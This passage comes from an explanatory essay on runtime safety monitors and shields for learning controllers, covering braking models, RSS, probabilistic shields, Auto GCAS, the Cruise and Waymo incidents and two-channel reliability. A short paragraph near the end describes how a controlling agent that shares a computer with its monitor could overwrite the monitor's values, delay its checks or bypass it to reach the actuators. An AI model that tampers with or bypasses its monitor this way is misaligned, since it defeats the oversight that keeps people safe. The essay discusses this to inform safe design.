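In this run, the road is slippery and full braking slows the car by only 4 m/s², but the monitor still uses 8. The car starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the controller requests +3 m/s². As before, the monitor allows the first request, refuses the second at 27.985 metres and 20.3 m/s, and brakes from then on. By its calculation, the car will stop 2.23 metres short of the wall. In fact the car needs 51.5 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at

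√(20.3² − 2 × 4 × 27.985) ≈ 13.7 m/s.

The readings were accurate, and the monitor applied its rule correctly at every check. But the car could not have stopped in time even if it had braked from the start, because on this road it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s and it had only 30.

If a sensor reads 3 metres too far, the car can hit the wall at up to 6.9 m/s, however fast it was going. With a wrong braking figure, the impact speed rises with the car's initial speed. If the real braking is *b* m/s² instead of the assumed 8, and the monitor starts to brake at the edge of its calculated safe set, a car travelling at *v* hits the wall at *v*√(1 − *b*/8). With brakes at half strength, it hits at 71 percent of its initial speed. Even if *b* is 7, an error of one-eighth, a car that was doing 20 m/s hits the wall at 7.1 m/s.

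### Allowing for the worst case

Hobbs and colleagues describe the standard remedy, a non-deterministic model that gives a range of possible next states:

*x*₍*k*+1₎ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ), with *w*ₖ in *W*

The *disturbance* *w* stands for whatever the monitor can't predict, such as a gust of wind or a wet patch, and *W* is the set of values the engineers allow for. The fallback must keep the system in the safe set for every value in *W*, as in the theorem of Hsu and colleagues.

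For the car, this means the monitor assumes the weakest braking in the range. The table shows how much this assumption restricts the car on a road where the brakes work perfectly.

| Weakest braking allowed for | Distance reserved for stopping from 20 m/s | Top speed 50 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 28.3 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 26.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 20 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 200 m | 10 m/s |
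| 0.5 m/s² | 400 m | 7.1 m/s |

A monitor that assumes braking of only 4 m/s² could not have saved a car already 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Had it been running earlier, it would have kept the car from getting that close at that speed. But on a dry road it brakes 25 metres earlier than necessary, and a monitor that allows for ice makes the car drive very slowly even in summer. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues observe in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) that engineers have to keep the bounds tight to avoid this excess caution, so the bounds can't also cover large changes in the machine.

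### Disturbances without a bound

Engineers often model gusts and similar disturbances with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which makes large disturbances very unlikely but sets no limit on their size. No safe set can therefore contain the system under every possible disturbance. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever.

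The paper therefore bounds the *K-step exit probability*, the chance that the system leaves the set within *K* steps. If the chance of leaving is *p* at each step, given that the system has not left already, the total is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* ≈ *Kp* when *Kp* is small.

Suppose *p* is one in a billion and the monitor checks ten times a second. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the chance of leaving the set is about 3.6 in 100,000 per hour. Over a year of continuous running, it is about 27 percent. Although the monitor is deterministic, its guarantee is only a probability of staying inside the set, and that probability falls with time. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives this accumulation of constant risk as the reason guarantees for all time become impossible.

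Meeting the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour would require *p* to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If disturbances are normally distributed, this takes a surprisingly small increase in the margin, from the 6 standard deviations that give one in a billion per step to 7.5. But the calculation relies on the normal distribution being accurate far beyond any disturbance that anyone has measured, and a distribution fitted to smooth roads doesn't account for potholes.

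Other methods rely less on a particular curve. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the *scenario approach*, which samples possible disturbances and requires the controller to be safe under every sampled disturbance. It also notes that an approach based on the average outcome in the worst few percent of cases can be quite conservative in practice.

### Shields that accept some risk

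Shields need a different rule when every action carries some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) modelled the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states, the actions and the probability of each result. Their software calculates the risk of each critical decision in advance, and the shield uses those risks to restrict a learning controller. In the arcade game PAC-MAN and a study of service robots, shielded controllers needed orders of magnitude fewer practice runs to learn.

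Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 1 percent, a controller that takes 100 actions at that limit has a 63 percent chance of disaster. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee that the chance of reaching a bad state stays below a chosen limit.

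The paper also proves that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and be maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends a car down either the left road or the right road, each road has a shortcut with a 2 percent risk of a crash, and the total risk must not exceed 1 percent. A shield can allow either shortcut alone, because the car has only a one-in-two chance of reaching it, which keeps the total risk at 1 percent. If the shield allows both, the risk is 2 percent, so someone has to choose which shortcut to forbid. The table for the car on the slippery cells required no such choice, because it could allow every safe action at once.

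### Other drivers in the model

Most of what a car must avoid is under somebody else's control, so the monitor's model has to include other people. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the best-known model of this kind, states that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

The model, usually called RSS, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS aims to guarantee that a car never *causes* an accident. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay off the road. RSS turns the legal "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm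 others, into formulas.

The simplest rule concerns following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. Then it brakes too. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² ÷ 2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f² ÷ 2*b*_f,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b*ᵣ is the weakest braking it can count on, and *b*_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. If the front car is stationary and the response time is zero, this reduces to *v*²/2*b*, the stopping distance in front of the wall.

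Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 0.3 g, where 1 g is 9.81 m/s². It can then brake at 0.6 g or more, and the front car is assumed to brake at no more than 1 g. In the worst case, the rear car travels 72.4 metres before it stops and the front car travels 31.9 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.5 metres.

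When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, the car may do anything within the acceleration limit. It must then brake at *b*ᵣ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which does this never hits the one in front, if the front car never brakes harder than *b*_f and never reverses. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, also covers cars approaching each other in one lane, where both drivers are responsible for braking.

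How useful the rule is depends on *b*_f. A driver can't know how good the brakes of the car in front are, so a high value is safer. But at an infinite value, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so choosing them is partly a political decision about how much bad luck a driver must allow for.

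### Hills, ice and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars stop, but they can collide before stopping if the rear car has better brakes. If both cars are doing 25 m/s, and the front car can brake at only 0.3 g and the rear car at 1 g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero. The rear car actually needs 1.4 metres, because it closes in on the front car during its response time. Mobileye's proof had assumed that the front car brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues supplied a formula for the other case.

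Their larger objection is that nobody knows the braking figures in advance. Three effects can change them within seconds:

- **Slope.** Gravity pulls a car down a hill, and the car also presses less firmly on the road. On a 10 percent descent, tyres that could brake at 7.8 m/s² on the flat manage 6.8. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same descent leaves no braking at all.
- **Curves.** Tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. If they can provide 8 m/s² in total, a bend with a radius of 80 metres uses 5 of it at 20 m/s and leaves about 6.2 for braking.
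- **Friction.** The condition of the road under each tyre matters, not the average over a kilometre. The front car may brake on a cleared strip while the rear car, slightly to one side, is on ice.

The front car can also be an exception. Its owner may have fitted better brakes, or a boulder may fall in front of it and stop it faster than any brakes could. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap at 25 m/s for many combinations, including these:

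| Hardest braking by the front car | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g | Over 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 25.7 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 40.5 m | 16.7 m |
| Over 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72.4 m | 48.6 m |

A rule that covered the whole table would keep cars 727 metres apart even on a dry summer road. That distance might still be too short. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley where the front car slides up the far side and then back down into the car following it.

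Mobileye's paper already allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, which addresses part of this objection. Koopman and colleagues develop the same idea. They are unlikely to be hostile critics, since one of them, Weast, worked for Intel, which funded the research and was using RSS in its Mobileye test fleet. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, which they call *micro-ODDs* after the operational design domain. One might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers would prove the car safe within each set, and software would select the set that applies. The software could also act on hints, such as slowing the car when a ball rolls into the street, because a child is then more likely to follow.

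Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that it keeps the proof separate from the question of whether the car has selected the right set. This helps anyone writing a safety case, because it shows exactly where the doubt lies. But the selection is now part of the monitor, and it is probabilistic. A car that selects "dry road" just before a patch of ice behaves like the one that hit the wall at 13.7 m/s. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematical framework for managing these selections to future work.

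### When the machine changes

The bounds may be right when engineers calculate the safe set but wrong a year later, because brakes wear and cars carry heavier loads.

Stolz and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. A learned controller steered a small vehicle to a goal past ten round obstacles, and a shield kept the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance,

*mv*² ÷ 2*F*,

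where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *F* its greatest braking force and *v* its speed towards the obstacle. The team trained five controllers with *m* = 1 and *F* = 2. They then varied the force from 0.5 to 3.5 and the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 without telling the shield, and ran each controller 100 times at each setting. At the lowest force, the vehicle needs four times the distance that the shield allows for. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes and heavy vehicles, as one would expect.

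When the team gave the shield the new values, the collisions stopped at every setting. With weak brakes the shield intervened more often, and with strong ones the vehicle reached its goal more often. In many cases, also retraining the controllers made little difference.

This limits one of the main advantages of a monitor. Developers can retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again, but they must update the monitor if they change the brakes. The experiment also left out the hardest part, detecting the change, because software supplied that information to the shield. A worn brake pad isn't reported this way, and the simulation contained no noise that could hide the wear.

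In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that a machine should check for itself whether it is still within the limits under which regulators certified it. It would carry a description of its own parts and of the assumptions in its safety case. For example, if a sensor is supposed to report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the machine can conclude that the sensor is faulty.

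Another kind of check compares incoming data with the model. *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, by Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues, applies this check to a wing with vibration sensors, using wind-tunnel data from 266 combinations of airspeed and angle of attack. The software accepts a reading only if it lies within a set number of standard deviations of the model's prediction for some known flight condition. It then reports "stall", "no stall" or "uncertain". The paper's proofs hold only if the readings follow the assumed distributions, which in this case were normal.

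### An alarm for a certificate that no longer fits

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, built an alarm that adds up evidence across readings, since a long run of slightly strange readings probably isn't chance, even though a single strange one may be. The alarm tests a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. If those conditions hold, the chance that the system ever leaves the safe set is at most the value of *B* at the start. For the same reason, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars.

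If *B* is itself the product of machine learning, or the machine has changed, the condition about the average may be false. The alarm tests it by betting that *B* will rise. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each step multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (change in *B*),

where it chooses λ before the step. If λ is 2 and *B* rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the stake grows by 10 percent. While the certificate is valid these bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The alarm sounds when it does.

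In tests with two valid certificates, the alarm sounded in at most 0.9 percent of runs from any starting state. Cao and colleagues then tried two invalid certificates, one of which they had made invalid by adding a disturbance partway through each run. From about 80 percent of starting states, alarms were more frequent than a valid certificate would permit. In the runs with the disturbance, the system never left its safe set, whether or not the alarm sounded. The alarm tests whether the certificate is still valid, not whether the system is close to danger.

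The team also connected the alarm to an emergency stop on a robot arm controlled by a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating every movement command by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

| 180 runs with faults | Unsafe | Completed the task |
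|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 (46.11%) | 12 (6.67%) |
| Stop at the alarm | 19 (10.56%) | 10 (5.56%) |
| After correcting the controller with data from the runs | 1 (0.56%) | 101 (56.11%) |

These results used an early-alarm setting with a weaker limit on false alarms, although no fault-free run triggered the alarm. At the standard setting, 22.22 percent of the faulty runs were still unsafe. In many of the runs the alarm missed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

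The car on the slippery road has the same problem in an extreme form. Its monitor could detect the weak brakes after a tenth of a second of braking, when the speedometer reads 19.9 m/s instead of the predicted 19.5. By then the car is about 26 metres from the wall and needs nearly 50 metres to stop.

A machine can get evidence sooner by testing for it, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car might occasionally apply its brakes to check them. If this car had braked for a tenth of a second when it was 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it would have measured a deceleration of 4 m/s² with 58 metres left and needed only 48 to stop. But the measurement applies only to the road under the tyres at that moment, and the ice might begin ten metres further on.

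## Whether a safe action is always left

A car that detects its weak brakes 26 metres from the wall can no longer avoid the crash. The fourth premise of the guarantee is that every state the monitor allows still has a safe fallback action, which would rule out this case. This premise can fail even when the sensors are accurate and the model of the car is right.

### A lorry behind the car

In this run, the car's brakes and sensors work perfectly, but a lorry is following 10 metres behind it at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The engineers have extended the requirement so that the car must touch neither the wall nor the lorry, but they have kept the old stopping-distance check and still use full braking as the fallback.

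The car starts as usual, 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The monitor again allows one request to accelerate, refuses the next, and stops the car 2.23 metres short of the wall. The lorry then hits the back of the car at about 6.5 m/s, even if the lorry's driver starts braking when the car does.

Gentler braking would not have prevented this. The lorry needs 40 metres to stop. At the first check it has exactly 40 metres of road before the wall, not counting the space the car takes up, and the car's only safe option is to brake at 6.7 m/s² and stop right at the wall. The car goes a tenth of a second without braking, and by the second check the lorry has only 38 metres, so it hits the car at 4.5 m/s or more whatever the car does.

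A monitor that included the lorry in its safe set would have braked at the first check. But if the lorry had been 5 metres behind, the car would have had no safe action even at that check. The monitor does not control other road users, and their movements can remove the last safe action.

### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

If the controller of a factory arm requests a dangerous movement, the monitor can cut the motors and lock the brakes. The arm then normally stays safe until someone inspects it. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state, because it comes down if its controls stop working.

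Engineers call a component *fail-silent* if it produces no output after a fault instead of a wrong one. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well. A monitor that only shuts things down makes a learning controller fail-silent, which is enough for the factory arm. An aircraft also needs a second controller to take over. Shutting down the first controller still helps there, because its wrong commands can't interfere with the second controller's.

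The second controller is much less likely to shut down before the vehicle reaches safety if it only has to run for a short time. Suppose each of two controllers shuts down once in 10,000 hours on average, independently of the other. If a car needs 36 seconds to pull over after the first controller shuts down, it will lose both about once in ten billion hours. If an aircraft is three hours from the nearest runway, it will lose both about once in 33 million hours, which is 30 times more often than the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure condition.

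Many machines fall between these two kinds. A stationary car is safe in a car park but not on a railway crossing, and a car moving at 20 m/s needs at least 2.5 seconds of working brakes and steering to stop. Even the factory arm is unsafe if it freezes while pressing somebody's hand against a bench.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the student pilot over Arizona, is a fallback for a machine that cannot stop. It is meant to prevent a common kind of crash, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

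Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which was not enough. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that false alarms led pilots to switch the warnings off, that unconscious or disoriented pilots could not respond, and that others misread the warning or flew the wrong manoeuvre. A Pentagon safety review in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

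Work on an automatic system began in 1984. The first version relied on a radar altimeter to measure how close the ground was, and engineers added a digital map of the terrain in the early 1990s. The system now works in five steps:

1. It locates the aircraft on the map.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
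4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The recovery is always the same pull-up, so engineers can model in advance how much height it will take. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre themselves. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that this familiarity increased their trust in the system.

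The pilots' main concern was false alarms. Previous projects had defined a needless intervention by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team defined it by time. In the test dives that produced the 1.5-second limit, pilots also rated their anxiety as they pulled up, so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Niedober and colleagues report that the same limit worked for all types of aircraft, because the recovery model already accounts for how well each type can manoeuvre.

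Those 1.5 seconds also had to cover every error in the system. The map may be slightly wrong, the navigation unit may misplace the aircraft, and the real recovery may take more height than the model predicts, so the system starts the recovery early enough to allow for these errors. Larger errors would have forced the engineers to choose between needless interventions and crashes.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that by the autumn of 2010 the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that rules out a failure rate above about one in 560 recoveries, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. This is a good result for a system that acts rarely, but the bound is still far above one in a billion.

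### The rescue in May 2016

The student usually got tunnel vision gradually in hard turns, but that day he had no such warning. AOPA, an American pilots' association, quotes him as saying that the next thing he remembered was "just waking up and hearing 'recover.'"

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, the aircraft travels about 500 metres in the 1.5-second limit. By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death, and the aircraft descended below 4,400 feet. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, could not tell whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft until they reviewed the cockpit display recording afterwards.

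The fourth premise requires a fallback that can keep the system safe indefinitely, so it matters that the student woke up. A pull-up keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground, but someone still has to fly it home. If a learning controller failed permanently, an uncrewed aircraft would need a further fallback that could land it or keep it circling until a person took over.

### Pilots saved and crashes not prevented

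The highest published count, 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, comes from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated it in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts on the company's and laboratory's pages are undated, so they may differ only because the pages were last updated at different times. The laboratory's count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a rescue in July 2020.

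Some of these pilots might have woken up in time without Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who passed out in December 2025 in an F-16 that lacked the system. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before he came round and pulled up. But Auto GCAS activates at almost the last moment when recovery is possible, so a pilot would have to wake and react within about a second and a half. Most of the claimed rescues are therefore probably real.

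The same count leaves out crashes that the system did not prevent, including some where the aircraft did not have it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died late in 2014, just as the Air Force began installing it. Older F-16s have analogue flight controls that could not run the software. Taiwan's are of this type, and one that had not yet received the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that people should not assume Auto GCAS would have saved that pilot, because it takes its data from the mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed.

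Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes a similar, earlier case in South Korea, where an F-16 partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off in May 2023. In less than 30 seconds the fault disabled the navigation unit, Auto GCAS and parts of the pilot's display. He was in cloud, and his main and standby instruments showed the horizon in different positions. He ejected safely at 710 feet, and the aircraft crashed. The calculation with two controllers assumed that they fail independently, but here one fault deprived the pilot of both reliable instruments and the system meant to save him from disorientation.

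Auto GCAS also does not prevent collisions with other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about 24 percent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. It has flight-tested a combined system for preventing both ground and mid-air collisions, but that system still lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions. Even for ground collisions, engineers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98 percent of the historical cases.

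### Guarding a person

The controller in all these cases is a human pilot. The rescues support the claim that a monitor can ignore the controller's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about learning controllers, because pilots don't want to hit the ground and rarely come close to it. In a survey of 142 pilots, only about 12 percent had ever experienced an activation. A learning controller in training might reach the limit hundreds of times a day, and would run into rare errors in the map or the recovery model much sooner.

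People also adapt to a monitor. The pilot's display shows two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Test pilots liked the arrows because they made the system predictable, but Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. The engineers had assumed that pilots would fly as they always had. The estimate of how many crashes the system will prevent depends on that assumption, although the guarantee does not.

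Pilots wanted the final say over their aircraft, so the first test version always let them override the recovery. Mark Skoog of NASA, quoted by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The test team concluded that a full override would reduce protection. The production system still has an override, so the controller can still defeat its monitor.

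### Two driverless cars that did the wrong safe thing

Driverless cars can stop, and their developers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. Two incidents in San Francisco show that how safe this is depends heavily on where and when the car stops.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

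In the recall notice that followed, for 950 cars, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side impact, and it is one of the "safing missions" that engineers had proposed for such cars. Here it caused further injury, because the car had already reached the safest state available and the fallback took it out of that state. The causes included both bad perception and a fallback that was safe only if the perception was right. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a crash like this.

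Staying put can be the wrong choice too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In its account of the incident, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

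A fallback that relies on human help can work well for one car but fail for a fleet. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 50. If a power cut raises that to 300, the backlog grows by 200 a minute. After five minutes, 1,000 cars are in the queue, and the next one will wait ten minutes at its junction. The waiting cars can together block a fire engine, even though each is following a cautious rule.

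### The price of caution

Some of this caution depends on how large a margin engineers choose for the monitor. The example of the car and the wall roughly shows how quickly needless interventions increase with the margin.

Suppose a competent controller drives towards the wall at 20 m/s on a dry road. The distance from the wall at which it starts braking is normally distributed, with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so all but the very latest of these approaches are safe. The monitor intervenes whenever the controller has not started braking by the monitor's own limit.

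| Weakest braking the monitor allows for | Distance at which it intervenes | Share of approaches interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0.1% |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 1.1% |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 9% |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 50% |

The first small increase in caution multiplies the number of interventions by about eight, and the second multiplies it by about eight again. At the most cautious setting, the car brakes hard on every other approach. Passengers would complain, and the developer would be under pressure to relax the limit or switch the monitor off.

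Making a monitor more cautious can lead to more collisions if pilots respond by switching it off. Suppose a more cautious version of Auto GCAS could prevent 99.5 percent of ground collisions instead of 98, but its needless pull-ups led pilots to turn it off on a tenth of their flights. It would then prevent only about 90 percent. This is a good reason to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

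Developers also relax limits for defensible reasons. After the power cut, Waymo said its cars' confirmation requests dated from an earlier, more cautious stage of deployment, and that it would revise them to suit a larger fleet. It also planned to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. These changes should reduce the blockages, but people will catch fewer of the cars' mistakes if the cars request confirmation less often.

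Few intervention rates have been published, and they are hard to interpret without a matching figure for missed dangers. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives both for simulated laboratory robots. Its software translates written safety rules, such as a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, into checks on the robot's actions. With these checks added to an existing robot controller, interventions stayed below 0.5 percent and the robot still completed its tasks.

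A harder test used rules from sources that the translation software had not encountered in training.

| Translation software | Unsafe events | Needless interventions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 39.5% | 11.3% | 69.7% |
| Best version | 23.8% | 6.2% | 81.2% |

The better translation reduced both unsafe events and needless interventions, so improving safety doesn't always mean sacrificing availability, or the reverse. But even with the best version, the unsafe-event rate was nearly one in four. An operator who looked only at the low rate of needless interventions would have thought the robots much safer than they were.

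## How often a monitored learning system can still fail

The guarantee's fifth and last premise is that the monitor and the fallback work correctly and on time, and that nothing can alter or bypass them. Making the monitor deterministic does not ensure any of this.

### Half a second late

In this run, the sensors, the model and the brakes are as good as the monitor assumes, but half a second passes between the monitor's refusal and the start of braking, perhaps because another program was using the processor. As before, the monitor refuses the second request to accelerate when the car is 27.985 metres from the wall and travelling at 20.3 m/s. If the car holds that speed during the delay, it starts braking 17.835 metres from the wall and hits it at

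√(20.3² − 2 × 8 × 17.835) ≈ 11.3 m/s.

If the car goes on accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay, it hits the wall at 14 m/s.

Engineers can allow for a delay if they know how long it can last. A car that brakes immediately needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, while one that may accelerate for half a second first needs 39.3 metres. If the delay has no limit, no margin is large enough. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that analyse actions during operation, and the delay in these shields has no limit.

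Coding errors can be harder to notice. Suppose a programmer stores the speed as a whole number and drops the fraction. Every test at a whole-number speed would pass, but at 20.9 m/s the monitor would allow 25 metres for a stop that takes 27.3, and the car could hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

The proof also assumes that the controller only sends requests. If the controller and the monitor share a computer, the controller might overwrite the stored braking rate, use so much processor time that the check runs late, or send commands straight to the brakes. Unlike a network that only outputs one number per check, an agent that runs commands on a computer might be able to edit the monitor's memory, so its designers have to keep the monitor's rules where the agent can't change them.

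### A warning that the aircraft ignored

Even a working monitor can be useless if the rest of the system does not act on its output. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a flight from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005 in which two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel. The tanks feeding the other two were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere in the aircraft. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

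Two computers on the aircraft controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge. Both had known faults. The one in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and issued a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers normally had better data.

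A single wrong criterion for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy had disabled both the pumping and the warning. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Similarly, false angle-of-attack values on Qantas Flight 72 disrupted several functions because those functions relied on the same processing of sensor data.

### Why two failure rates cannot be multiplied

If a controller and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 dangerous situations, they will both fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent.

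Suppose one dangerous situation in 100 occurs in fog. The controller and the monitor each fail in a tenth of the foggy situations and never in clear weather, so each fails once in 1,000 situations overall. Even if fog is all that connects their failures, both fail together in

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

of situations, which is 100 times more often than one in a million. The general formula is

*p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

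Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B measure how difficult each situation is for each component. The covariance term is positive when the same situations tend to be difficult for both. Testers who measure the two rates separately learn nothing about this term. Littlewood and Rushby report that in careful experiments, programs written separately by different teams could not be assumed to fail independently. Having two programs usually helps, but it is hard to say how much in a particular system.

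### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this for one kind of pair. The idea came from work one of them did in the early 1990s on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could plausibly claim that the main system had no faults, but an assessor might think there was a good chance that the simpler one had none.

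Let A be the complex system and B the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby call B *possibly perfect*, where "perfect" means that B will never violate its critical safety requirement. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect.

If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, they make the worst assumption, which is that B fails whenever A does. Therefore

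P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

We can multiply the probability that A fails on a demand by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's imperfection is a property of its design as a whole and doesn't vary with the demand. Fog makes A more likely to fail today, but it doesn't put a fault into B's design. Learning that B has a fault somewhere also doesn't change the probability that A will fail on a particular demand.

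A program either has a fault or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability of a fault as the share of faulty programs among all those that the same development process could have produced. A formal proof that B meets its specification is good evidence that B is perfect but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. If B fails even once in the assurance tests, the developers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it entirely.

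### A case with numbers

Assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two systems may be connected. If A fails a test, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what both systems were for. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts, together with real common causes, into a single probability *C* and assume that the pair always fails if a common cause exists:

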